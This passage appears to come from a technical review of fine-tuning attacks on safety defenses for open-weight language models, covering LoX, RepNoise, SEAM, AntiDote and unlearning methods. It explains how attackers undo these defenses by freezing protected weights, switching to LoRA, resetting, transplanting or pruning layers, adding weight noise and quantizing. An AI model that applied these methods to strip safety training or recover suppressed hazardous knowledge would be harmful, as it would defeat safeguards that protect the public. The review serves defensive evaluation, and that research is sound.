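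Preference training exposes a different gap in PATCHER's simulated attack, which only raises the probability of harmful answers. The defense learns to keep refusals likely while that happens. Preference training uses pairs of answers, raising the probability of the harmful one and lowering that of the model's own refusal, while a constraint limits how far the model may drift from its starting point. Under this attack, the probability of refusals dropped steeply after about 500 steps, and PATCHER's advantage nearly disappeared. Running PATCHER's simulated attack for longer may not fix this. The researchers propose simulating attacks with several losses, much as TAR's designers added a new data order.

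The PATCHER paper also tests its attack with LoRA. At the simulated learning rate and a rank of 32, the attack succeeded on only 1.3% of prompts against the reference and 0.7% against PATCHER, so it was too weak to test the defense. At five times that learning rate, it succeeded on 67.5% against the reference and 61.0% against PATCHER.

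## Training parameters outside the protected subspace

An attacker who has a model's weights can choose which of them to train. This matters for defenses that strengthen only certain layers, neurons or directions in weight space, together called the protected subspace. The test for such a defense is to keep the protected subspace fixed and train everything else. It applies to T-Vaccine, which perturbs the embeddings in selected layers only, and to LoX, which amplifies a few directions in each weight matrix.

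A fine-tuning service can freeze the protected weights so that customers can't change them, but a developer who releases a model's weights can only try to make training in the protected subspace less useful to an attacker.

### What a blocked direction costs the attacker

If a model has two parameters and its harmful loss has the gradient $g = (3, 4)$ at the released weights, a small gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss by about $\eta \|g\|^2 = 25\eta$. If the defense blocks the first axis, the attacker can still update the second parameter, which lowers the loss by about $16\eta$, or 64% as much. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 25/16 makes up the difference, and the weights then move only 1.25 times as far as in the unrestricted step.

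The same calculation works for a block of $k$ dimensions in a space of $d$. If $P$ projects onto the blocked directions, the fraction of the first-order loss reduction that remains is

$$r = 1 - \frac{\|Pg\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

For a gradient in a random direction, $r$ averages $1 - k/d$, so blocking 6 of 4,096 directions would leave 99.85% of the reduction.

The argument fails when the harmful gradient lies almost entirely inside the block. With a gradient of $(10, 0.1)$ and the first axis blocked, only 0.01% of the reduction remains. To make up for that in one step, the attacker would have to move the weights 100 times as far, and the first-order approximation would probably no longer hold. A defender can stop the first step by blocking just one dimension, the direction of $g$. But the harmful gradient changes with the attacker's data and as the weights move, so a block that contains it at release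 may not contain it later.

The value of $r$ also says nothing about where training ends. These two harmful losses both start at 12.5 and have the gradient $(3, 4)$ at $(0, 0)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x+3)^2 + (y+4)^2\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = \tfrac{1}{50}(25 + 3x + 4y)^2$$

If $x$ is frozen at 0, training $y$ can lower $\mathcal{L}_1$ only to 4.5, because no other parameter can replace $x$. Training $y$ can lower $\mathcal{L}_2$ to zero, at $y = -6.25$. The second model is redundant, meaning that different combinations of parameters produce the same behavior. Whether an attacker can get around a protected subspace depends largely on which of these cases a real language model resembles.

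### LoX and its six directions

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, start from two versions of a model, one before safety training and one after. The difference between them, $D$, is the change that safety training made to a weight matrix. Singular value decomposition writes this change as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from largest to smallest. LoX adds an extra copy of the largest ones:

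$$W_{\text{released}} = W_{\text{safe}} + \alpha P_k D$$

$W_{\text{safe}}$ is the matrix after safety training, and $P_k$ keeps only the part of the change in its top $k$ output directions. Perin and colleagues set $k$ to the smallest number of directions that reproduces the safety of the full change, which was 6 for their main Llama-2 model. With $\alpha = 1.25$, the change in those directions becomes 2.25 times its original size.

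LoX is based on the assumption that fine-tuning damages safety by counteracting the change in these top directions. As evidence, Perin and colleagues measured what share of the total change from the base model lay in the top ten directions. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the share fell from 0.387 to 0.218. But an update entirely outside those directions, about one and a half times the size of the safety change, would produce the same fall by adding to the total, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning counteracted anything. An attacker avoiding the protected subspace would make that kind of update.

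They then fine-tuned the model on five data sets, with and without LoX. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful prompts for which a judge model gave the answer the worst possible score.

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 11 | 0 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32 | 9 |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52 | 7 |
| 10 examples of an absolutely obedient assistant | 84.3 | 42.3 |
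| 100 harmful examples | 63 | 9 |

These are large improvements, but the attacks were small. Training on the 100 harmful examples took 100 steps, and training on the 10 obedience examples took 20. The obedience figure with LoX averages three runs that scored 12%, 38% and 77%. An attacker could run the training several times and keep the best result, which would be much closer to the undefended model's 90%.

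LoX's effect also depended on the model. On a Llama-2 model with less safety training, it raised the obedience attack's average success rate from 69.3% to 81.3%. On two Mistral models, it reduced the damage from Alpaca by only 3 percentage points. Perin and colleagues tested longer training and higher learning rates only on the mathematics and Dolly data. LoX usually still helped, but at the highest learning rate on mathematics it did no better than the original model, and after the second pass it did worse.

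None of these attacks avoids the six directions, although an attacker could often identify them. LoX enlarges the top components without rotating them, so decomposing the difference between the released model and the base model recovers the same directions. The attacker needs the base model to do this, and Perin and colleagues point out that anyone who has it already has a model without the safety training. An attacker has more reason to use this method if the released model is also more capable than the base.

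### Whether safety has its own place in the weights

A protected subspace would be easier to defend if safety occupied a separate part of the weights and harmful training had to change that part. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for such a part in two Llama-2 chat models in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored each weight by roughly how much the loss would change if it were set to zero, first on refusals of harmful requests and then on ordinary instructions. They selected the weights that ranked high on the first score but not on the second.

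Removing fewer than 3% of the weights in the smaller model raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Wei and colleagues used a similar method for directions and found that fewer than 100 out of 4,096, or about 2.5%, were critical. Preserving accuracy required excluding weights that also mattered for ordinary abilities. When they removed the weights most important for refusals without this exclusion, accuracy fell to about 35%.

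The critical weights are therefore necessary for the model's existing refusals. To test whether protecting them would keep fine-tuning from weakening those refusals, Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and trained the rest on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The table shows attack success in percent.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
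|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing weights helped against fine-tuning on 10 examples but made almost no difference against 100, even with two-thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. The result is the most direct evidence that training outside a protected region can undo safety behavior, and the attack didn't need harmful data. But their measure counts any answer without the usual refusal phrases as a success, so it doesn't show whether the answers were useful to an attacker. They also report no comparison with freezing randomly chosen weights, so the benefit at 10 examples may come from having fewer weights to train.

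Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, approached the question from the other side by examining where fine-tuning changes the weights. They worked with five models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each, they took the change made by alignment training and ranked its directions by size, much as LoX does. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics or harmful data and measured how much of the resulting update $\Delta$ lay in the top $k$ directions:

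$$\mathcal{E}_k = \frac{\|P_k \Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

This is the share that blocking those directions would remove. It rose linearly with $k$ for both harmful and useful updates, and was about the same for the top alignment directions as for random ones. The harmful updates thus behaved like the random gradient in the formula above. If the same holds for a model protected with LoX, six directions would contain only about 0.15% of a harmful update.

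A direction's share of the update does not measure its effect on behavior, though. Ponkshe and colleagues kept only part of each harmful update and scored the resulting model's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The aligned Llama-2 model scored 1.74, and the full harmful update raised its score to 3.41.

| Share of directions kept | Top alignment directions | Randomly chosen alignment directions |
|---|---|---|
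| 1% | 1.81 | 1.74 |
| 25% | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| 50% | 2.61 | 2.09 |
| 75% | 2.90 | 2.63 |
| 99% | 3.15 | 3.13 |

The top quarter of the directions produced 36% of the increase in harm, compared with 10% for a random quarter, so a defender has some reason to concentrate on the top directions. But they also accounted for more of the benefit from useful training, so any change in these directions seems to have a large effect.

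In another test, Ponkshe and colleagues removed the top directions from an update trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing the top directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random ones did, but it did not improve safety any more. They also compared the main directions of different updates. The harmful update never overlapped most with the alignment update, and it often overlapped more with the useful update.

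Wei and colleagues found weights that existing refusals depend on, while Ponkshe and colleagues found that training which weakens those refusals is not confined to the directions that alignment changed most. These findings are compatible because damage to a small part of the model can disable a safeguard, even if protecting that part doesn't prevent damage elsewhere.

Ponkshe and colleagues applied their projections after training had finished, which probably underestimates what an attacker can do. Half of a finished update may work badly because it was trained together with the other half. An attacker who excludes some directions from the start lets the remaining ones adjust, as $y$ does in the second two-parameter loss.

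### Training within a restricted space

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested how much an attacker can achieve under a severe restriction of this kind. They used rank-1 LoRA, so the change to each weight matrix was $\Delta W = BA^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ are column vectors. They chose $A$ at random, froze it, and trained only $B$. On Llama-3.1, all eight random choices of $A$ produced a model that gave harmful answers to more than 65% of harmful prompts.

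This restriction is far tighter than blocking six directions. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, fixing $A$ to a random vector of length 1 leaves on average only 1/4,096 of the first-order loss reduction. The attack still worked, presumably because larger steps compensated for much of this shrinkage and there were many harmful solutions to find. A real language model seems closer to the redundant example than to the one in which each parameter has a separate function.

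The eight updates were nearly perpendicular to one another, with cosines below 0.01 in absolute value. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence of many independent routes to a harmful model, but the cosines would almost certainly be small even if all eight attacks had used the same $B$. The cosine between two updates is the cosine between their $A$ vectors multiplied by the cosine between their $B$ vectors, and random $A$ vectors with thousands of entries are almost always nearly perpendicular.

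The test has limited implications for LoX, which protects output directions. In this attack, $A$ restricts which inputs the change responds to, but $B$, which determines the output directions, is free. All eight attacks could therefore have changed the output directions that LoX protects. A test of LoX would have to restrict $B$ instead. Lu and colleagues also name no defended model in this experiment, so it is evidence about redundancy in an ordinary safety-trained model.

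They prove that a random $A$ almost always leaves some slope to follow, and extend the proof to defenses that block a few directions. The proof requires the gradient remaining after blocking to be nonzero, so it doesn't cover a harmful gradient that lies entirely within the blocked directions. It also gives no lower bound on the slope when some of the gradient lies outside them.

Two of their other experiments limited how far the model could move, but not in which direction. In the first, they penalized distance from the original weights while training on 500 harmful examples. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance stayed at about 0.9. Harmless training without the penalty moved the weights by more than 2. In the second, they penalized changes in the model's internal representations, which Vaccine and T-Vaccine try to make harmless.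 The share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%, while the average change stayed at about 35 units. An attacker therefore may not need to leave a protected neighborhood if harmful models already exist inside it, and a defense would have to remove those models too.

Lu and colleagues propose their own defense, which keeps the model's final internal state on harmful prompts close to its original value during fine-tuning. It adds a term to the training loss, so only a provider who controls the training can use it.

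*HARC* (2026) describes another defense, which links a model's internal directions for harmfulness and refusal while changing only a low-dimensional region. On Llama-3.1, about 160 harmful examples returned the defended model to baseline behavior, roughly as many as an ordinary safety-trained model withstood. *HARC* attributes this to the small size of the region, since an attacker only has to disturb what the defense shifted. If that is right, an attacker can break the defense by training within the protected subspace and doesn't need to train parameters outside it. Of two rival methods in the same test, one partially resisted up to about 400 examples. The other never gave a harmful answer, but it already refused nearly every request.

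A narrow defense thus has two possible weaknesses, and running a single unrestricted attack can't distinguish them. A tester could run the attack three times, once training all the weights, once training only those outside the protected subspace, and once training all except a random subspace of the same size. If the second attack does much better than the first on the defended model, updating the protected directions hinders the attack, and an attacker can avoid this by freezing them. If all three do equally well, the protection adds little. Running the same attacks on the undefended reference would show whether the restriction itself weakens them.

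*Gradient Immunity* (2026) reports a much stronger result for a defense that tries to place harmful training in a null space, a set of directions in which updates have no effect. In six settings, the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning was the same as at release. The defense is a gate that acts when the training software computes gradients. Its threshold was set to block every example in a reference set of harmful data, then kept fixed during the attack. If the gate blocks all the harmful examples, they supply no gradient, so training on them doesn't change the model. The result shows that the gate recognizes such examples, but not that the weights would resist training by an attacker who controls the software and can remove the gate.

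### Switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning also determines which changes an attacker can make to the weights. A test is defense-aware in this respect when it uses the method that the defender didn't simulate. TAR simulates full fine-tuning and resisted some LoRA attacks less well, so LoRA was the informative test. AntiDote simulates LoRA, so it should be tested with full fine-tuning.

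Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote*, train a second network, called a hypernetwork, to attack the model. It reads the internal activations that a harmful prompt produces in a layer and outputs a LoRA patch for that layer. The two networks take turns. First the hypernetwork learns to produce patches that make the model prefer a harmful answer $y_h$ to a safe answer $y_s$. Then the defender trains the model to prefer the safe answer with the patch attached, by minimizing

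$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log s\left(\log p_{\text{adv}}(y_s \mid x) - \log p_{\text{adv}}(y_h \mid x)\right)\right]$$

where $p_{\text{adv}}$ is the probability under the patched model and $s$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A separate loss, computed without the patch, preserves ordinary abilities. Producing a patch takes one pass through the hypernetwork, so the defender doesn't have to simulate a whole run of fine-tuning.

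AntiDote assumes that a real attack will resemble these patches. The patches are harder to resist than fine-tuning in one respect, because the hypernetwork can make a new one for each prompt, whereas an attacker's training produces a single set of weights for all prompts. But the patches have low rank, and the hypernetwork can produce only a small part of the possible low-rank changes.

Resistance to low-rank changes doesn't guarantee resistance to larger combinations of them. Suppose that a model has one 2 by 2 weight matrix and that its harmful loss after a change $\Delta W$ is

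$$\mathcal{L}_h = (1 - \det \Delta W)^2$$

Every rank-one matrix has a determinant of zero, so no rank-one patch can lower the loss from 1. Adding the identity matrix, which has rank two, lowers the loss to zero. A defender who trained against every possible rank-one patch would see no attack succeed on this model.

A defense trained against simulated full fine-tuning can still fail against LoRA, because LoRA training follows a different path through the weights, even though full fine-tuning can in principle make every change that LoRA can. LoRA also often needs a higher learning rate, so a tester who changes only the method may run an attack too weak to be informative, as one of the LoRA tests of PATCHER was.

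Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with between 0.6 and 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on a mixture of 20% harmful and 80% ordinary data. On Llama-3.1, the harmfulness score was 5.9% with AntiDote, 8.8% with Booster and 38.1% with only ordinary supervised training. AntiDote had the lowest score on nine of the ten models, and Booster scored slightly lower on the other. AntiDote also preserved accuracy well. However, when the ordinary data was school mathematics, Booster and Vaccine both had lower harmfulness scores than AntiDote.

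Booster did well against this attack, which suggests that the attack was mild. When Lu and colleagues trained the same Llama model for 20 passes on mixtures with only 10% harmful data, harmfulness averaged 62% with Booster and 71% without a defense. AntiDote's small lead over Booster in the milder test is therefore weak evidence of how it would do in the harsher one. Sanyal and colleagues also tried 52 other attacks, including jailbreak prompts and direct changes to the weights. They don't specify in their main text whether the fine-tuning attacks used LoRA or trained all the weights, so it is unclear whether AntiDote has passed its most relevant test.

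With LoRA, the attacker also chooses which matrices receive a patch. Wang and colleagues first attacked SEAM with patches on two kinds of matrix in the model's attention layers, then extended the attacks to seven kinds across the model. Harmfulness rose from 5.1% to 8.6% in one attack and from 6.4% to 7.6% in the other, while accuracy fell by about 3 and 4 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to self-destruction. However, the wider attacks also came closer to the 10% limit for harmfulness, and the researchers report no wider attack on the undefended model for comparison.

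### SEAM with its middle layers frozen

SEAM's cosine term covers the gradients of the whole model, so by design SEAM has no small protected subspace. Wang and colleagues froze layers 10 to 20 of Llama-2's 32 layers and repeated the harmful training at five learning rates.

Freezing the critical layers helped the attacker at four of the five rates, raising both the model's accuracy and its harmfulness. The largest effect was at the second-highest rate, where freezing raised accuracy after the attack from 25.8% to 37.3% and harmfulness from 0.2% to 6.4%. The model still collapsed at the highest rate, with accuracy of 25.4%. The result at that rate supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that self-destruction persists when critical layers are frozen, but at the second-highest rate freezing prevented nearly half of the drop in accuracy.

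Harmfulness never exceeded 6.7%, so the attack failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that training the remaining layers is a less effective way to make a model harmful. An attack on the undefended model with the same layers frozen would test this explanation. Their table has a row for this attack, but all ten post-attack figures are identical to those from the earlier attack with no layers frozen. Without separate results for the undefended model, the low harmfulness could be due to SEAM or to a weak attack.

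They also argue that SEAM sets its trap in every layer. The cosine term doesn't require that, because it sums the contributions of all the layers. In a model with two layers of one weight each, a harmful gradient of $(2, 1)$ and a capability gradient of $(-2, 1)$ have a cosine of −0.6, so they are opposed overall. If the attacker freezes the first layer, the remaining gradients are both 1, and each step improves both losses.

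Measuring the cosine separately in each layer would be a more targeted way to find out whether SEAM has such a layer than freezing the middle of the model. Wang and colleagues plot harmful and ordinary gradients for several individual weight matrices, and the two sets point in opposing directions. But those matrices all come from layers 12 and 14, which the attacker in this test had frozen.

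## Reinitializing or perturbing noised layers

RepNoise alters activations in every layer, so an attacker has no unaltered layers to train. Before harmful training begins, a tester can try to undo those alterations by resetting the altered layers to random values, replacing them with layers from a related undefended model, or adding random noise to their weights.

### How RepNoise scrambles harmful text

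Rosati and colleagues designed RepNoise so that a model's activations, the vectors inside its layers, would carry as little information as possible about harmful text. They argue, under simplifying assumptions about training, that this makes a harmful model as hard as possible to reach by fine-tuning. The defense minimizes its own version of the removal loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, \ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

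The first term is the prediction error on safe answers, which keeps the model usable. The other two terms come from harmful answers to the same questions.

1. The defender masks the tokens that the harmful and safe versions share, mainly the question. The model must still understand a harmful question to refuse it, so only the answer should turn into noise.
2. At every layer, the defender compares the activations on the harmful answer with fresh samples of Gaussian noise. The noise term is the average distance between the two.
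3. The defender applies the model's output head, which normally converts only the last layer's activations into token probabilities, to every layer. This gives a harmful loss for each layer, and training pushes the average up (gradient ascent). A logarithm keeps this term from dominating.
4. One gradient step updates the weights.

The distance in step 2 is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two clouds of points using only samples from each. It adds the average similarity between points within each cloud and subtracts twice the average similarity between points in different clouds:

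$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a, a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(n, n') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a, n)$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are activations, $n$ and $n'$ are noise samples, and $k$ is a similarity that falls from 1 toward 0 as two points move apart. One example is $k = e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the points. With this $k$, if two activations are both at 3 and two noise samples are at −1 and 1, the result is about 1.43. It falls to zero if the activations move to −1 and 1.

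### Results and ablations

Rosati and colleagues trained RepNoise for one pass over 10,000 pairs of harmful and safe answers, then attacked it with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. The table shows average harmfulness scores from a classifier. The last four rows are ablations, and a dash marks a combination the paper doesn't report.

| Model | $3 \times 10^{-5}$, 1,000 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$, 10,000 | $6 \times 10^{-5}$, 1,000 | $6 \times 10^{-5}$, 10,000 | $8 \times 10^{-5}$, 1,000 | $8 \times 10^{-5}$, 10,000 |
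|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-2 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Without noise term | 0.08 | – | – | – | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Without ascent term | 0.77 | – | – | – | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Without masking | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Ascent at the last layer only | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

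Every component mattered, and noise without ascent gave no protection. Before the attack, the defense lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, only from 46% to 45%. But the defender trained on the same examples the attacker used. Harmfulness after the attack stayed at or below 0.14 when Rosati and colleagues held out whole categories of harm from the same data set, but it reached 0.74 when they attacked with 100 examples from a different set of harmful questions.

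Stronger versions of the original attack also succeeded. Training on 10,000 examples at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ raised harmfulness to 0.74, and two passes at $8 \times 10^{-5}$ also worked. At two other learning rates, the harmfulness score for RepNoise was zero because the attacked model no longer wrote fluent text, so some of the defense's apparent resistance is due to the model collapsing.

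The defense was also hard to reproduce. Changing the random seed for defense training from 42 to 7 raised the score after the largest attack in the table from about 0.12 to 0.75. For a third seed, the defense withstood three passes according to one appendix, but the score was 0.77 after one pass according to another. Outside testers later overturned the original conclusions by changing details such as the seed and the training software.

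### How deep the removal goes

To find out which layers matter, Rosati and colleagues froze some of them while training the defense, then attacked the whole model.

| Layers frozen during defense training | $3 \times 10^{-5}$, 1,000 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$, 10,000 | $6 \times 10^{-5}$, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Output head | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
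| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The defense failed completely when the earliest layers kept their original weights. Oddly, freezing only the last layer nearly defeated the defense against 10,000 examples, but freezing layers 20 to 31 did no harm, even though that range includes the last layer if the numbering starts at 0, as the table suggests. Results varied so much with the seed that single runs like these can show that early layers matter, but not much about finer differences.

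Rosati and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a layer's activations and predict whether the text is harmful. The probes did significantly worse on a version of RepNoise with $\beta = 4$ than on the undefended model, which seems to confirm that the defense removes information. But that version scored 0.65 after the largest attack. For the version in the main results, with $\beta = 0.001$, average probe accuracy was 0.003 lower than for the undefended model, which was not a statistically significant difference.

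The version that resisted best had therefore lost almost none of the information the probes could detect. It may have lost other information, since the probes test whether a model can recognize harmful text, not whether it can write it. It is also unclear which term the change in $\beta$ affected, because $\beta$ multiplies the ascent term in the paper's equation but the noise term in its pseudocode.

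Later work undermines the theory behind the defense. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that a model can relearn a task immediately even when its outputs contain no information about that task. In one of their examples, the input $x$ is 1 or −1, the correct answer is $x$ itself, and the model outputs $abx$. At $(a, b) = (0, 1)$ the output is always zero, but one gradient step of size 1 gives $(1, 1)$, where the model is always correct. At $(0, 0)$ the output is also always zero, but so is the gradient, so training doesn't change the weights. How fast an attacker recovers a capability therefore depends on the values of the weights left after the defense, even when the outputs are identical.

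### Resetting the altered layers

A reset replaces a layer's weights with new random ones, which removes whatever the defense did there along with everything else the layer had learned. RepNoise alters the whole model, so resetting every altered layer means training a language model from scratch, which the threat model assumes the attacker can't afford.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, on a task. They then removed that ability from its activations while preserving its ability to do another task, and counted the training steps needed to recover the removed ability.

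| Starting point | Steps to recover the task |
|---|---|
| Scrubbed model (average of three runs) | 252 |
| Same model, never trained on the task | 75 |
| Random weights | More than 1,000 |

A full reset took at least four times as long as attacking the scrubbed model directly. In one run, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues cut recovery from 280 steps to 25 by rescaling weights without changing any outputs, so an attacker may have much faster options than a reset.

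A partial reset is more plausible. The freezing experiment suggests starting with layers 0 to 10, since RepNoise failed when they were frozen. But early layers process all text, and resetting them would give the later layers inputs unlike any they were trained on. The attacker would have to repair general language ability with a large amount of ordinary text before or during harmful training. Nobody appears to have published this test on RepNoise, so it is unknown how much training the repair would take.

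*Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) tested whether resetting the last layers of an image classifier would remove a backdoor, a hidden behavior planted by an attacker. The researchers fine-tuned the network after each reset. The backdoor survived until they reset the last four layers, and by then accuracy had fallen from 88.33% to 79.49%. The network is far smaller than a language model and the reset covered late layers, so the numbers don't transfer, but the result shows that fine-tuning may not restore what a reset destroys.

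A tester who resets layers in a RepNoise model needs to measure capability as well as harm. Rosati and colleagues' original attacks included a randomly initialized Llama-2, which after training on 10,000 harmful examples had a harmfulness score between 0.82 and 0.86, higher than the undefended model. It had learned to imitate the training text, and the classifier rated the imitation as harmful. The tester should also reset the same layers in the undefended model. If both models then need the same amount of training to become harmful and capable, the layers that were not reset provide no protection.

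### Replacing layers from an undefended sibling

A sibling is a model that shares the defended model's ancestry but lacks the defense, such as the version from just before defense training. Its layers fit into the defended model much better than random ones because the two models still represent text in similar ways. Swapping in the sibling's layers removes the defense from those layers and loses only the useful things the defended model learned there after the two diverged. Repair should take little compute, perhaps a short training run on ordinary text so that the old and new layers work together.

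But an attacker who has the sibling rarely needs to transplant anything. If the defended weights are $W_0 + D$, where $D$ is the change made by the defense, then replacing every altered layer gives back $W_0$, which is the sibling itself. The attacker can fine-tune the sibling instead. The BERT-Tiny results show the advantage of doing so, since the model that had never learned the task needed 75 steps, less than a third as many as the scrubbed one.

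A developer therefore gains little from adding RepNoise to a model whose undefended version is already public, such as Llama-2. As with LoX, an attacker who has the undefended version needs the defended one only if it is more capable, for example because the developer trained it further before adding the defense. Research on Llama-2 is still valid because Llama-2 stands in for a model whose undefended version stays private.

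Researchers can also use replacement to locate a defense within a model. Putting the original layers 0 to 10 back into a finished RepNoise model would test whether the later layers resist harmful fine-tuning on their own. The freezing experiment suggests that they would not, but it isn't conclusive, because its later layers were trained alongside unaltered early ones. This test, too, seems to be missing from the literature.

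### Adding noise to the weights

The third test adds a random matrix $E$ to each altered weight matrix and then trains as usual. On average, the noise increases the squared distance from the undefended weights from $\|D\|^2$ to $\|D\|^2 + \|E\|^2$, so it doesn't reverse the defense. The attack can work only if the defense depends on a delicate arrangement of weights that noise disrupts more than it disrupts general ability.

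In the extreme case of the model with output $abx$, training is stuck at $(a, b) = (0, 0)$, but a small perturbation frees it, as in the earlier two-parameter model released slightly off its flat point. At $(0, 1)$, the attacker can train without a perturbation. A defense can be hard to train and still be robust once trained, so RepNoise's sensitivity to its training settings doesn't establish that a small perturbation would undo it.

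Larger noise does more damage to useful function, ranging from small noise that would need little repair to large noise that would approach a full reset. Noise with a tenth of the weights' standard deviation changes a layer's output by roughly 10% on a typical input, and the errors can build up across 32 layers.

Adding noise to the gradients is a different test from adding noise to the weights. Gradient noise enters at every training step, scaled by the learning rate $\eta$. With plain gradient descent and independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, it moves each weight by only about $\eta\sigma\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, or about $16\eta\sigma$ after 250 steps. Weight noise is applied once, before training, and the attacker can make it as large as they like. The SEAM paper tested gradient noise, so its result is little evidence of whether a defense survives weight noise.

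No one seems to have published a test that adds noise to the weights of a model defended with RepNoise. Such a test would need a control that receives the same repair training without the noise, because ordinary training alone may weaken RepNoise. When Rosati and colleagues first fine-tuned the defended model on a harmless bilingual news data set, their smallest attack raised harmfulness to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without that fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on four other harmless data sets had no such effect.

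### Pruning and short retraining on similar defenses

Pruning is a targeted form of reset that sets selected weights to zero. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used it on RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs a model's activations on hazardous text. As Wei and colleagues had done for refusals, they removed the weights that mattered on hazardous text but not on a general knowledge test. They also pruned models trained with NPO, another unlearning method, and DPO, a form of ordinary safety training. In a separate attack, they found the direction at each layer in which a protected model's activations differed from the original model's, and removed that direction while the protected model was running. The table shows accuracy in percent on four-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25 and the original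 model scored 64.4.

| Method | Before attack | Share of weights pruned | After pruning | After removing directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 0.9 | 54.0 | 64.7 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 2.0 | 40.4 | 45.1 |
| DPO | 27.9 | 2.4 | 50.4 | 50.7 |

Pruning the RMU model barely reduced its general ability, with MMLU accuracy falling from 57.1% to 56.5%. Neither attack trains the model, so the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights. The second attack requires the original model, which already gives an attacker the knowledge, so the attack is useful only for showing that RMU hid the knowledge without erasing it. Łucki and colleagues note that an attacker without the original model could approximate it by fine-tuning the protection away.

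*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found the same weakness in other methods that, like RMU, redirect activations. Fine-tuning, removing directions and pruning often restored accuracy to nearly the original model's level.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested RepNoise against less targeted pruning. The study used eight methods, including RepNoise, to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights. Its attacks included removing the 15% of weights that contributed least to the model's activations, disturbing the activations directly, and fine-tuning for 1 to 50 steps. The table shows percent accuracy on hazardous biology questions, and conversation scores out of 10 before any attack. Circuit breakers push activations on harmful topics away from their original directions.

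| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

RepNoise resisted prompts almost perfectly but lost nearly all its protection when the model was tampered with. Fine-tuning was especially effective at removing protection. A single step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. One such step can't teach a model hazardous biology, so those methods had left most of the knowledge in place. TAR held up better, but the model it produced could barely hold a conversation.

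Che and colleagues used RepNoise to suppress knowledge, with their own settings and only 1,600 hazardous examples, so their results don't directly measure the version Rosati and colleagues built to block harmful answers. Still, if a few steps of fine-tuning are enough to undo the defense, an attacker has no reason to reset the noised layers.

### Quantization

Quantization reduces a model's memory use by storing each weight with fewer bits. It rounds every weight to the nearest of a small number of values, which disturbs the weights as added noise does and can reverse a defense. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that quantizing unlearned models, without any training, often restored the knowledge they were supposed to have lost.

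*QUAIL* (2026) explains why. With $N$ bits, the range of the weights divides into $2^N$ buckets of width

$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^N}$$

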